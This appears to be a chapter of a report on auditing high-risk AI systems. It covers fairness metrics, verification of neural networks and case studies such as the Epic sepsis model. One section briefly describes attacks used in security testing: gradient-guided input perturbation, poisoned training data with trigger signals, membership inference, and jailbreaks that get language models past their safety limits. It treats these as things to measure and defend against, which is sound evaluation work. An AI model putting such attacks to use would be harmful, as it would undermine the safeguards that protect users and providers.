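Technical papers often treat the four-fifths rule as the law. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, for instance, calls it the dominant legal test for adverse impact in the United States. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) argues that this confuses a screening rule with a legal finding. Courts prefer tests of statistical significance and choose among them based on the facts of each case.

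The first stage of a claim of disparate impact, or of indirect discrimination in EU law, is closest to comparing selection rates. The next stage, justification, is closer to measuring precision. Under the US guidelines, a procedure with adverse impact is discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, for example by showing that its results correlate with job performance. The guidelines have no direct counterpart to equal true positive rates, but a claimant could use unequal rates to argue that a system rejects good candidates from her group.

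Whether law should start from selection rates is disputed. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that legal frameworks use them where there is no objective record of who was qualified, and recommends improving frameworks that rely on them. An employer can also equalize selection rates while making bad decisions. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey, warns that equal selection rates are particularly easy to game. In the example, choosing 450 people from group B at random would make the rates equal, but only about 90 of them would be qualified. The survey still considers selection rates suitable when records of who was qualified are unreliable, as they often are in hiring.

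The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official standing. In June, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive rules on selection procedures effective January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers would remain liable for disparate impact, so they would still need to measure it, but without a familiar rule of thumb.

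### Biased outcome labels

True positive rates and precision depend on labels, the records of who was qualified, repaid a loan or reoffended. If the labels are biased, a larger sample reduces the random error in these measures but not the error caused by the labels.

In the hiring example, the labels might come from managers' ratings of past employees. If 300 people in group B are qualified but managers rated 100 of them too low, the data show only 200 qualified people. The system learned from the same ratings, so it selects 10% of those 100 people, as it does with everyone else who has a low rating. It therefore selects 160 + 10 = 170 of the 300 qualified people, a true positive rate of 57%. The test still gives 80% for both groups, because it counts the rejection of the other 90 underrated people as correct.

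Biased labels can also create or enlarge a difference in base rates. The COMPAS data record new arrests, and someone can commit a crime without being arrested. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51% and 39% is due to policing. The mathematical conflict remains for the recorded labels, but it may be smaller or absent for the crimes people actually commit, which are what courts care about.

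Selection rates avoid this problem because calculating them requires no labels. But they can't show whether the system chose the right people, so an auditor who distrusts the labels should look for a better record of performance. Sales figures or a skills test might reveal that the managers' ratings were too low, though these measures can also be biased.

### Missing data on protected characteristics

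The AI Act now lets deployers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect bias, but many organisations have never collected these data. Some auditors instead estimate ethnic origin or sex from names and addresses.

Errors in these estimates usually make a gap look smaller. Take two groups of equal size with selection rates of 45% and 24%. If the estimate is right for 80% of people in each group and its errors have nothing to do with who gets selected, the measured rates are

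0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 24 = 40.8% and 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 45 = 28.2%.

The ratio rises from 0.53 to 0.69. If the estimate of people's group is right only 65% of the time, the ratio rises to 0.83, and the system passes the four-fifths rule. Auditors who know the error rate can correct for it, but they need a sample of people whose group they know, and the correction widens the margin of error.

An employer that expects unfavourable results may prefer not to collect the data. The US guidelines counter this by letting agencies infer adverse impact when an employer has failed to keep the required records and employs unusually few members of a group. Federal policy is now moving towards collecting less data. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) reports that on 8 December the commission voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year.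 The reports didn't cover rejected applicants, so they couldn't show selection rates, but investigators used them to decide which employers to examine more closely. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that companies have misused the data to favour some groups and that the agency can still subpoena data in its investigations.

### Changes after the test

A test result can become outdated even if the system doesn't change. If the share of qualified applicants in group B falls from 20% to 10% and the error rates stay the same, the system selects 80 qualified and 90 unqualified people from that group. Precision for the group drops from 67% to 47%, and the ratio of selection rates drops from 0.53 to 0.38. A new recruitment campaign that attracts many less experienced applicants could cause this.

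The deployer can calculate selection rates every month as decisions come in. Error rates and precision take longer, because the deployer has to wait for the outcomes. The deployer can therefore treat a sudden change in selection rates as an early warning and run a new test with up-to-date labels. The change alone doesn't prove that the system has become less fair, since the applicants may have changed.

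### Choosing the measure after seeing the results

The hiring system can treat qualified people in both groups equally and still select members of group B about half as often, so its provider and a critic can each truthfully report the finding that supports their case. If either of them chooses the measure after seeing the results, readers learn little from that finding. Ferrara and colleagues warn that auditors can hide real bias in this way and ask them to report every measure they tested. Anyone reporting results can similarly choose the groups, the cut-off score and the period to suit their case.

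The remedy is to commit to these choices in advance, as clinical researchers do. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means*, reports that a draft European standard on bias would require providers to justify a measure for each risk and set their tolerances before testing. If the technical file included a dated plan, an assessor could check that the provider followed it. This stops providers from changing the measure or tolerances after testing, but a provider that already knows its model's weaknesses can still choose a measure that hides them.

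### Finding the cause of a gap

Selection rates of 45% and 24% don't show why the gap exists, but if recruitment has several stages, the employer can narrow down the cause by calculating the rates at each one. The US guidelines tell employers to do this when the whole process has an adverse impact. The gap might, for example, arise almost entirely in the software that reads CVs rather than in the scoring model.

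An explanation can suggest which inputs to a scoring model produce the gap. The postcode example showed how average feature attributions divide a gap in mean scores among the inputs. If they point to career breaks, the employer can retrain the model without that input and repeat the test. If the new model finds qualified people just as well and selects the two groups more equally, the old one will be hard to justify. Under the guidelines, employers should choose the procedure with less adverse impact when two are about equally valid. If precision falls sharply, the employer has a better case for keeping the input. The second test provides the decisive evidence, but with the explanation the employer can avoid retraining the model once for every input.

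Finding the cause may become more important for claimants in the United States. According to the Justice Department, the June opinion requires them to show that a specific hiring practice directly caused the unequal outcomes, and to identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal results. Courts don't have to accept this reading. If they do, claimants will lose if they have only the selection rates. Evidence that the system penalises career breaks, for example, would give them at least a specific practice to challenge.

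An explanation can also give auditors reason to doubt the labels, which the fairness measures assume are correct. In the example with biased ratings, the test showed equal true positive rates and did not reveal that managers had underrated 100 people. If an explanation shows that the model gives people lower scores for career breaks, an auditor can compare the ratings of past employees who took breaks with their sales figures. That comparison might reveal the managers' bias, which the model had learned from the ratings.

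Explanations are most useful when a group is too small to test. In such cases, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends examining the structure of the decision procedure, the features it uses and the causal path from the protected characteristic to the outcome. Suppose only 12 refugees apply for a job and an interpretable model rejects anyone without a school certificate from an EU country. A significance test on 12 people could establish little, but anyone who reads the rule can see that it excludes most people educated elsewhere. With a black box, the auditor could use paired tests, changing only the country on each certificate. Whether the employer may insist on an EU certificate depends on what the job requires.

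## Attack tests and mathematical proofs of robustness and fairness

A test on a sample can estimate how often a system fails, but some claims about a high-risk system are false if it fails even once. A bank might claim that a small error in an applicant's file never changes the decision, or that the applicant's recorded sex never does. Testers can search for a counterexample to such a claim and, for some models, prove that none exists.

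### Failed attacks and proofs

Local robustness means that no change to a given input within a set size alters the output. Let f(x) be the decision on an applicant whose file contains the numbers x, and let ε be the largest change allowed to any of them. The decision is locally robust if

f(x′) = f(x) for every file x′ in which each number differs from the one in x by at most ε.

An attack test searches for a file x′ that breaks this rule, often by following the model's gradient towards inputs that would change the decision. If the search succeeds, the claim is false, and anyone with access can confirm this by running the model on x′. A failed search doesn't prove the claim, because it may have missed such a file. If ten inputs can each take 100 values within the set, a single file has 10²⁰ versions, and a million attempts cover one in a hundred trillion of them. The rule of three doesn't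 help much, because it puts an upper bound on the share of inputs on which a model fails, and an attacker needs only one such input.

A proof covers every file in the set, including those nobody would think of trying. It doesn't cover files outside the set or show that the original decision was right, since a model that refuses everyone is also perfectly robust. A useful model can't be robust for everyone, because an applicant who scores just above the cut-off will fall below it after some tiny change. Developers therefore report the share of test cases for which the decision is robust.

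For an interpretable model, the proof can take one line. In the earlier postcode model, income has a weight of 0.6, so an error of up to 0.05 in income moves the score by at most 0.03. If the cut-off is 0.50, no such error changes the decision for anyone who scores below 0.47 or at least 0.53. Proofs about neural networks take more work because the effect of one input depends on the others.

### What security tests measure

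AI systems can fail by accident, but some people will also try to make them fail. Nolte and colleagues explain that machine-learning researchers use "adversarial robustness" to mean resistance to altered inputs and, more broadly, to tampering with training data and attempts to extract the model or reconstruct its data. The EU's earlier policy papers counted resistance to attack as robustness, but the Commission moved it under cybersecurity in its first draft of the AI Act. Readers of a provider's "robustness" report should therefore check whether it covers deliberate attacks.

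The usual measure for altered inputs is robust accuracy, the share of test cases that the model still gets right after an attacker has changed the input within the permitted set. The measured figure is an upper limit on the true one, because a stronger attack can only lower it. A provider that uses a weak attack will therefore report a high figure.

To measure resistance to poisoned data, testers train one copy of the model on clean records and another on a set that includes tampered records, then compare the two copies' accuracy. Tampering can also affect only inputs that contain a particular signal, much like the hospital tags in the planted-fault experiments. Accuracy on other inputs then stays the same, so testers also measure how often the signal changes the answer.

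Testers often check for leaked data by trying to tell from a model's outputs whose records the developer used for training. Suppose a tester takes 1,000 people from the training data and 1,000 others, and a program identifies 70 of them as being in the training data, 60 of them correctly. Over all 2,000 people, the program is right 52.5% of the time, hardly better than a coin flip. But an attacker who acts only on the 70 names is right 86% of the time. A provider that reports only the average could make a serious leak look harmless.

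Nolte and colleagues also count jailbreaks, inputs that get a language model to bypass its safety limits, as a cybersecurity matter. Jailbreaks are hard to cover with a proof because nobody can describe the set of possible texts as those within a small numerical distance of one original.

### Proof by bounds and case splitting

Neural networks multiply their inputs by weights, add the results and apply a simple non-linear step. A common choice is ReLU(z), which leaves a positive z unchanged and turns a negative z into 0. Consider the small network

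f = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1),

with both inputs between 0 and 1. Suppose someone wants to prove that f is at most 1.5.

The simplest method calculates the range of possible values at each step of the network. The differences x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 both lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1, and the sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it adds the maximum values of two terms that cannot both be 1 at the same time. ReLU(x1 − x2) is 1 only when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and ReLU(x2 − x1) is then 0.

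Splitting the problem by which input is larger removes the slack. If x1 ≥ x2, then ReLU(x2 − x1) is 0 and ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most 1, so f is at most 1. If x2 is larger, the same argument works with the inputs swapped. One of these cases always holds, which proves the claim that f never exceeds 1. If the claim had been that f is at most 0.9, the verifier would have found a counterexample at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

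Sometimes a better bound makes the split unnecessary. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1) / 2. Putting this line in place of both ReLUs gives

f ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1) / 2 + (x2 − x1 + 1) / 2 = 1,

because the inputs cancel. Simple ranges lose the information that both terms depend on the same difference, and the lines preserve it. The strongest verifiers use lines of this kind, adjust their slopes to tighten the bounds, and split into cases only where the bounds don't settle the question.

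Splitting can require a huge amount of computation, because each ReLU that might be either positive or zero can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce more than a billion. In their 2017 paper on a verifier called Reluplex, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a method that could always decide quickly whether one exists would also quickly solve a large family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

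*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems made by turning logic puzzles with up to 100 true-or-false variables into ReLU networks. Each network has a counterexample exactly when its puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every such puzzle. Because the puzzles have known answers, they are also useful for finding bugs in verifiers.

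### How much verifiers can settle

The worst case is a poor guide to typical networks. VNN-COMP measures what verifiers achieve in practice by running them on rented computers of equal cost. Its main track in 2026 had 3,373 tasks, each with a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier settles a task by proving the property or producing a counterexample. The table shows four of the 13 verifiers.

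| Tool | Tasks settled | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| α,β-CROWN (winner) | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 | None listed |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 (46%) | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal tool that runs a standard attack and then calculates linear bounds, without splitting the problem into cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Hardware may explain part of the gap, because the winner used a graphics processor and SuperSimple did not. Even so, the results suggest that a simple attack finds most of the detectable faults in these networks, while proving that a fault is absent takes much more sophisticated methods.

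Vibecheck came second. Its team used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, to build most of it over two months. Writing a competitive verifier no longer seems to require years of specialist work.

The smallest network had about 100 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest had 138 million. Size is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify, because the difficulty also depends on how many inputs may vary. In some networks with more than 60 million parameters, only two or five inputs could vary. A small credit-scoring network with a few dozen inputs is well within the range of sizes that verifiers handle, although none of the competition's 30 sets of tasks concerned credit or hiring. Mistral Small 24B, one of the language models that Karvonen and Marks tested on résumés, has about 170 times as many parameters as the largest network in the competition.

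Networks that are easy to verify also tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained specifically for provable robustness. The permitted change applies to every colour value in the image, on a scale with 255 steps. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

| Network and permitted change | Correct on unaltered images | Proved correct for every permitted change | Undecided |
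|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard width, 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide, 2 steps | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width, 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

For the standard network with changes of up to 2 steps, the true robust accuracy lies between 66.0% and 72.6%, depending on how many of the undecided cases are robust. For the wide network, it lies between 60.3% and 74.6%. The standard network has the higher proved accuracy, but the ranges overlap, so either network could be more robust. A regulator who compares providers by proved accuracy would partly reward models for being easy to verify.

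Moving from 2 steps to 8 lowers accuracy even on unaltered images, to 57.2%. A provider must therefore decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up for protection against larger changes, a choice the AI Act leaves open.

### The gap between the proof and the product

A proof helps only if it covers the changes that will occur in practice. In one VNN-COMP benchmark for robot vision, the camera movements include a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot's camera will move much further than that, so the benchmark gives little assurance about a robot, though it is still useful for comparing verifiers.

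Sets of sentences are even harder to define. Casadio and colleagues proposed the safeNLP benchmark, which deals partly with chatbots that must recognise when a user asks whether they are human. They reworded each question by changing characters and words and by using a language model. They then converted every rewording into a list of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier must prove that a small network classifies every point in the box correctly.

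The box contains every rewording that the creators generated, but a real user's wording may fall outside it. The proof also covers only what happens after the sentence is converted into numbers, not the much larger language model that converts it. A similar proof about hiring software would cover the small network that scores a CV but not the language model that converts the CV into numbers.

Rounding creates a further gap. Verifiers usually reason about exact numbers, but computers round at every step, which can change the result near a decision boundary. VNN-COMP used to accept counterexamples that broke a specification's constraints by a small margin, so in principle one verifier could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be right under the rules. Since 2026, the organisers have required a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. Ladner and colleagues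 acknowledge that borderline cases may still depend on details of the computer and its software. A few tools, such as PyRAT, can account for rounding on ordinary processors.

Verifiers can also have bugs, as the 94 errors by NeuralSAT show. The organisers usually don't know the right answer to a task, so when tools disagree, the tool that reports a counterexample has to provide it. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. Researchers are working on verifiers that write out each proof for a separate program to check, and Ladner and colleagues hope to make this compulsory eventually. Until then, a provider can reduce the risk by running two verifiers that work differently.

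The largest gap is that a proof about a network doesn't cover the system around it. VNN-COMP examines networks in isolation. A related competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for whole control systems that include a network, such as a vehicle whose movements change the network's next input (Sasaki et al., 2026). The software in the Uber car in Tempe discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever her classification changed, and it delayed braking by design. A proof that the classifier was robust to small changes in an image would have left both faults in place.

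### Certificates that hold with a stated probability

Randomised smoothing gives up certainty in exchange for being usable on networks of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed its best-known form in 2019. Instead of running the model once, the developer adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on every noisy copy and takes the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA a lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and pB an upper limit on the probability of any other answer. The vote can't change as long as the total change to the input is smaller than

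R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. R is an ordinary geometric distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The formula comes from asking how quickly an attacker can shift the vote. Moving the input by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Even for the least favourable model, this lowers Φ⁻¹(pA) by at most r/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most r/σ. The two answers can draw level only when

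Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ = Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ,

and solving for r gives R.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and 930 of 1,000 noisy copies of an image get the answer "cat". With at least 99.9% confidence, the true probability of "cat" is above 0.90, so all other answers together have a probability below 0.10. Then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The certificate holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty, because an unlucky sample of noise could have made "cat" look more common than it is. If the image consists of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, a distance of 0.64 allows an attacker to change every value by about 3/255, or only one value by 0.64.

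Increasing the number of noisy copies gives a larger certificate, but with diminishing returns. R is about 1.2 if all 1,000 copies agree, and only about 1.9 if all 100,000 agree. Adding more noise to each copy also gives a larger R for the same probabilities, but the model makes more mistakes.

The method works without access to the model's internals. However, the certificate covers only the vote, so it doesn't apply if the provider then sells the faster original model. The method also suits images better than loan applications, because adding a little noise makes sense for a pixel but not for a yes-or-no field such as "owns a home". Nor can a single distance sensibly combine euros of income with years of credit history.

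### Proving individual fairness

Computer scientists use "individual fairness" for several related properties. In its simplest form, it means that changing only the protected characteristic never changes the result. If a is the protected characteristic and x stands for everything else in the file, the property is

f(x, a) = f(x, a′) for every x and every pair of values a and a′.

A paired test checks this for the files in the sample, and a proof checks it for every possible file. The difference matters when a fault affects only unusual applicants. Suppose a small network calculates

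score = income + 0.2 × ReLU(s − 5 × income),

where income lies between 0 and 1 and s is 1 for men and 0 for women. When income is 0.2 or more, s − 5 × income can't be positive, so the ReLU is 0 and sex has no effect. When income is 0.1, a man scores 0.2 and a woman 0.1. A paired test on past borrowers, few of whom are very poor, could easily miss this. A verifier that splits the range of incomes at 0.2 proves the property for the upper part and finds a counterexample in the lower one.

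Fairify, a tool that Biswas and Rajan presented in 2023, works much like this. It divides the possible files into regions, removes the neurons that stay at 0 throughout a region, and passes the smaller network to a general-purpose solver. For each region it reports a proof or a counterexample, or leaves the question open if it runs out of time. Biswas and Rajan tested it on 25 networks and found that it settled more cases than the solver did on its own.

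FairQuant, by Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), also calculates the share of individuals for whom the result is provably fair. In experiments with networks trained on four standard data sets, it was more accurate than earlier tools and several orders of magnitude faster. A percentage is more informative than a pass or fail, but readers need to know what it is a percentage of. In the income example, the proof covers 80% of the range of incomes, but it would cover only half of the applicants if the other half had incomes below 0.2.

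Unless the provider adds constraints to rule out impossible combinations, a verifier may report a counterexample such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The network does treat this imaginary person differently by sex, but no real applicant is harmed. An assessor should check that the constraints don't also rule out unusual people who do exist.

General-purpose verifiers have also begun to support fairness. A fairness property compares two runs of the same network, and the specification language VNN-COMP used until recently couldn't express that comparison. According to Ladner and colleagues, the version released in 2026 can, and one of the participating tools, NNV, now handles fairness properties.

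Like paired tests, these tools can't rule out discrimination through a proxy. The postcode model never receives the applicant's ethnic origin, so it is trivial to prove that changing only ethnic origin wouldn't change the score. The model therefore passes the strictest possible test of individual fairness in this sense, but the average scores of the two groups still differ by 0.24, a difference that a bank must justify under equality law.

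A stricter property could let the postcode change along with ethnic origin. The postcode model fails it, because moving from a good postcode to a bad one lowers the score by 0.4. But any other model that gives weight to the postcode would also fail, even if a court would accept how it uses the postcode. People have to decide on legal and moral grounds, rather than mathematical ones, which inputs may legitimately differ between comparable people.

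A model that fails the simple property doesn't necessarily produce unequal outcomes either. The model in the earlier joint-account example fails it but gives women and men the same average score. Whether the difference between groups stays within a limit depends on who applies, so a proof would need data or assumptions about the population as well as the model itself.

### AI-written proofs about ordinary software

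Proofs about conventional software now take much less effort. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes Anthropic's work with Theorem, a formal methods firm. They started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then had to prove that the program would pass for every input up to a certain size.

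EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs for 239 fuzz-test entry points in 123 widely used open-source libraries, produced in a few weeks. Each proof establishes that the compiled program ends normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, for any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs assume a particular type of processor, a mathematical model of how Linux behaves, a fixed amount of memory and a program that does one thing at a time. They don't rule out other bugs in the libraries.

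The proofs run to about 180 million lines, but nobody has to read them to trust them, because a small program within the proof assistant Rocq checks every step. If Claude makes a mistake, the result is a rejected proof, not a false guarantee. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed. One of them, in a library that reads XML files, caused the library to write beyond the memory set aside for certain inputs. This is good evidence that proof attempts can find faults that long and careful testing misses.

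The method works well for crashes because everyone agrees what a crash is. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and choosing realistic assumptions. A checked proof holds only for the specification and the model of the computer it uses. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing how much skill this takes, but the logical point is sound.

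The distinction matters even for the conventional parts of a hiring system. The program that dropped a job from the warehouse applicant's CV didn't crash, so even a correct proof that it never crashes would not have helped her. To catch the fault, developers would have needed a specification such as "every job listed in the CV appears in the output". They can state that precisely for a structured form, but hardly for a free-text CV.

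A learned model raises a further difficulty because its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which the surrounding code treats as data. A developer could prove that the code multiplies the weights correctly, never runs out of memory and logs every decision, but the same proof would hold if the model were fair, sexist or had random weights. Anthropic's result therefore supports claims about the software that runs a model, which is part of the security that Article 15 requires. It does not show whether the model is accurate, robust to altered inputs or fair. Those claims need the methods described above or measurements on data.

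### Shorter proofs from understanding the model

Two of the researchers on the Anthropic project, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, had earlier worked on a way to use explanations in proofs about learned models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest number in a short list. One can prove how accurate such a model is by running it on every possible list. With four numbers and 64 possible values for each, there are about 16.8 million lists, and every extra number multiplies the work by 64.

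Understanding how the model works can shorten the proof. Roughly, the model gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output. Instead of checking each list separately, a proof can then check that a larger number always gets sufficiently more attention than a smaller one, and that the copying still works in the worst case. The first check requires comparing 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs.

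Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies and applied them to 151 trained models. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the model, and a more faithful understanding gave better guarantees. If the explanation is wrong, the proof is still valid, but it guarantees a lower accuracy than the model really has, or nothing useful. The strength of the guarantee therefore gives researchers an objective way to judge an explanation, which the ratings and plausibility checks discussed earlier did not.

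The approach has also worked on a somewhat harder task. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects, which gives 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs. Their explanation led to a proof that ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The guarantee was weaker for the rest, so either the explanation didn't fit those networks or the proof's estimates were too loose.

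Such losses are the main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models. Trained weights contain many small irregularities that follow no pattern anyone can describe. A proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way, even if they mostly cancel out in practice. Over many layers, these worst cases build up until the guarantee is worthless.

A formula can also define the right answer for both tasks, but not for hiring or lending. Individual fairness might be a better target, because it can be stated without knowing who deserves the job. Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by using knowledge of where language models represent race and gender. In principle, similar knowledge could shorten a proof that a name never changes the decision. They tested the bias reduction with more paired tests, so their evidence applies only to the résumés and names they tried.

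## How faults were found in systems already in use

Hospitals, banks and welfare offices have the provider's test results, some documentation and perhaps explanations of individual outputs for the systems they use, but rarely mathematical proofs. Outsiders have closely examined a few of these systems after they were put into use, and the published cases show what kind of evidence revealed a fault or cleared the system.

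### A health score that predicted costs

US hospitals and insurers use commercial scores to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

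The existing evidence about the score was reassuring. It did not use race as an input. The developer had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, the next year's costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used tools of this kind, including this one, and had also judged them by how well they predicted costs.

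Obermeyer and colleagues compared the score with patients' health. They had diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

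The fault arose because the developer chose costs as the model's target. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, perhaps because poverty, distrust or doctors' behaviour kept them from getting care. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are. The researchers could work this out because they knew the target, which is the kind of fact that belongs in a technical file. A feature attribution would probably not have revealed the problem. It might have correctly attributed a patient's low score to low spending in the previous year, and a doctor would have had little reason to object.

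Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected only a little of the bias. Among the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have made it 26.9%.

To test a remedy, the researchers trained new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. In its data, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the model to predict a combination of health and costs reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

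The researchers got their data from the hospital. They signed no confidentiality agreement and had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished, so the company could not have influenced or blocked the result.

### A sepsis alarm outside its developer's tests

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that warns staff about patients at risk, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), the first version was a regression with fixed coefficients. This is a simple kind of model, but Epic kept it proprietary.

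Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, using the same ranking measure described earlier for credit models. University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

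Both sets of figures may be correct. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis on its own terms but objects to its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. Hospitals need to know whether an alert comes before a patient becomes seriously ill, and billing codes are a poor record of when that happens. The model could therefore pass verification by meeting its developer's requirement and still fail validation because it didn't do what hospitals needed.

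*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that another cause was the use of antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model may partly have been repeating the doctor's own judgement, too late to be useful. An explanation would have helped here, because anyone who saw antibiotics on the list of inputs could have become suspicious, but it took patient data to find out how poor the alerts were.

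A model's performance in one outside test may not hold elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that external validations of the first version of the Epic sepsis model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, though such hospitals particularly need a good warning system.

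Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, so it is harder to follow than the first, and hospitals can tune it on their own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had tuned it. For each health system, they set the alert threshold at the score that caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
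|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The first version did worse at all four systems, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. So the more complicated model was more accurate, but Epic had also changed its definition of sepsis and allowed local tuning, and either change could explain the improvement. The thresholds show why each hospital needs its own test. If the Michigan hospital had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The last row matters because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the other figures leave out up to 30% of sepsis cases.

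Outside validation probably contributed to the improvement, but the old model stayed in use. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. The testers had access to a customer's records, so they could compare alerts with what happened to patients without asking Epic for the model's code.

### The Apple Card complaints

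In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that his limit on Apple's new credit card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple described a similar experience. When the entrepreneur complained, customer service could not explain the difference. Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions, reviewed both couples' files and within days raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

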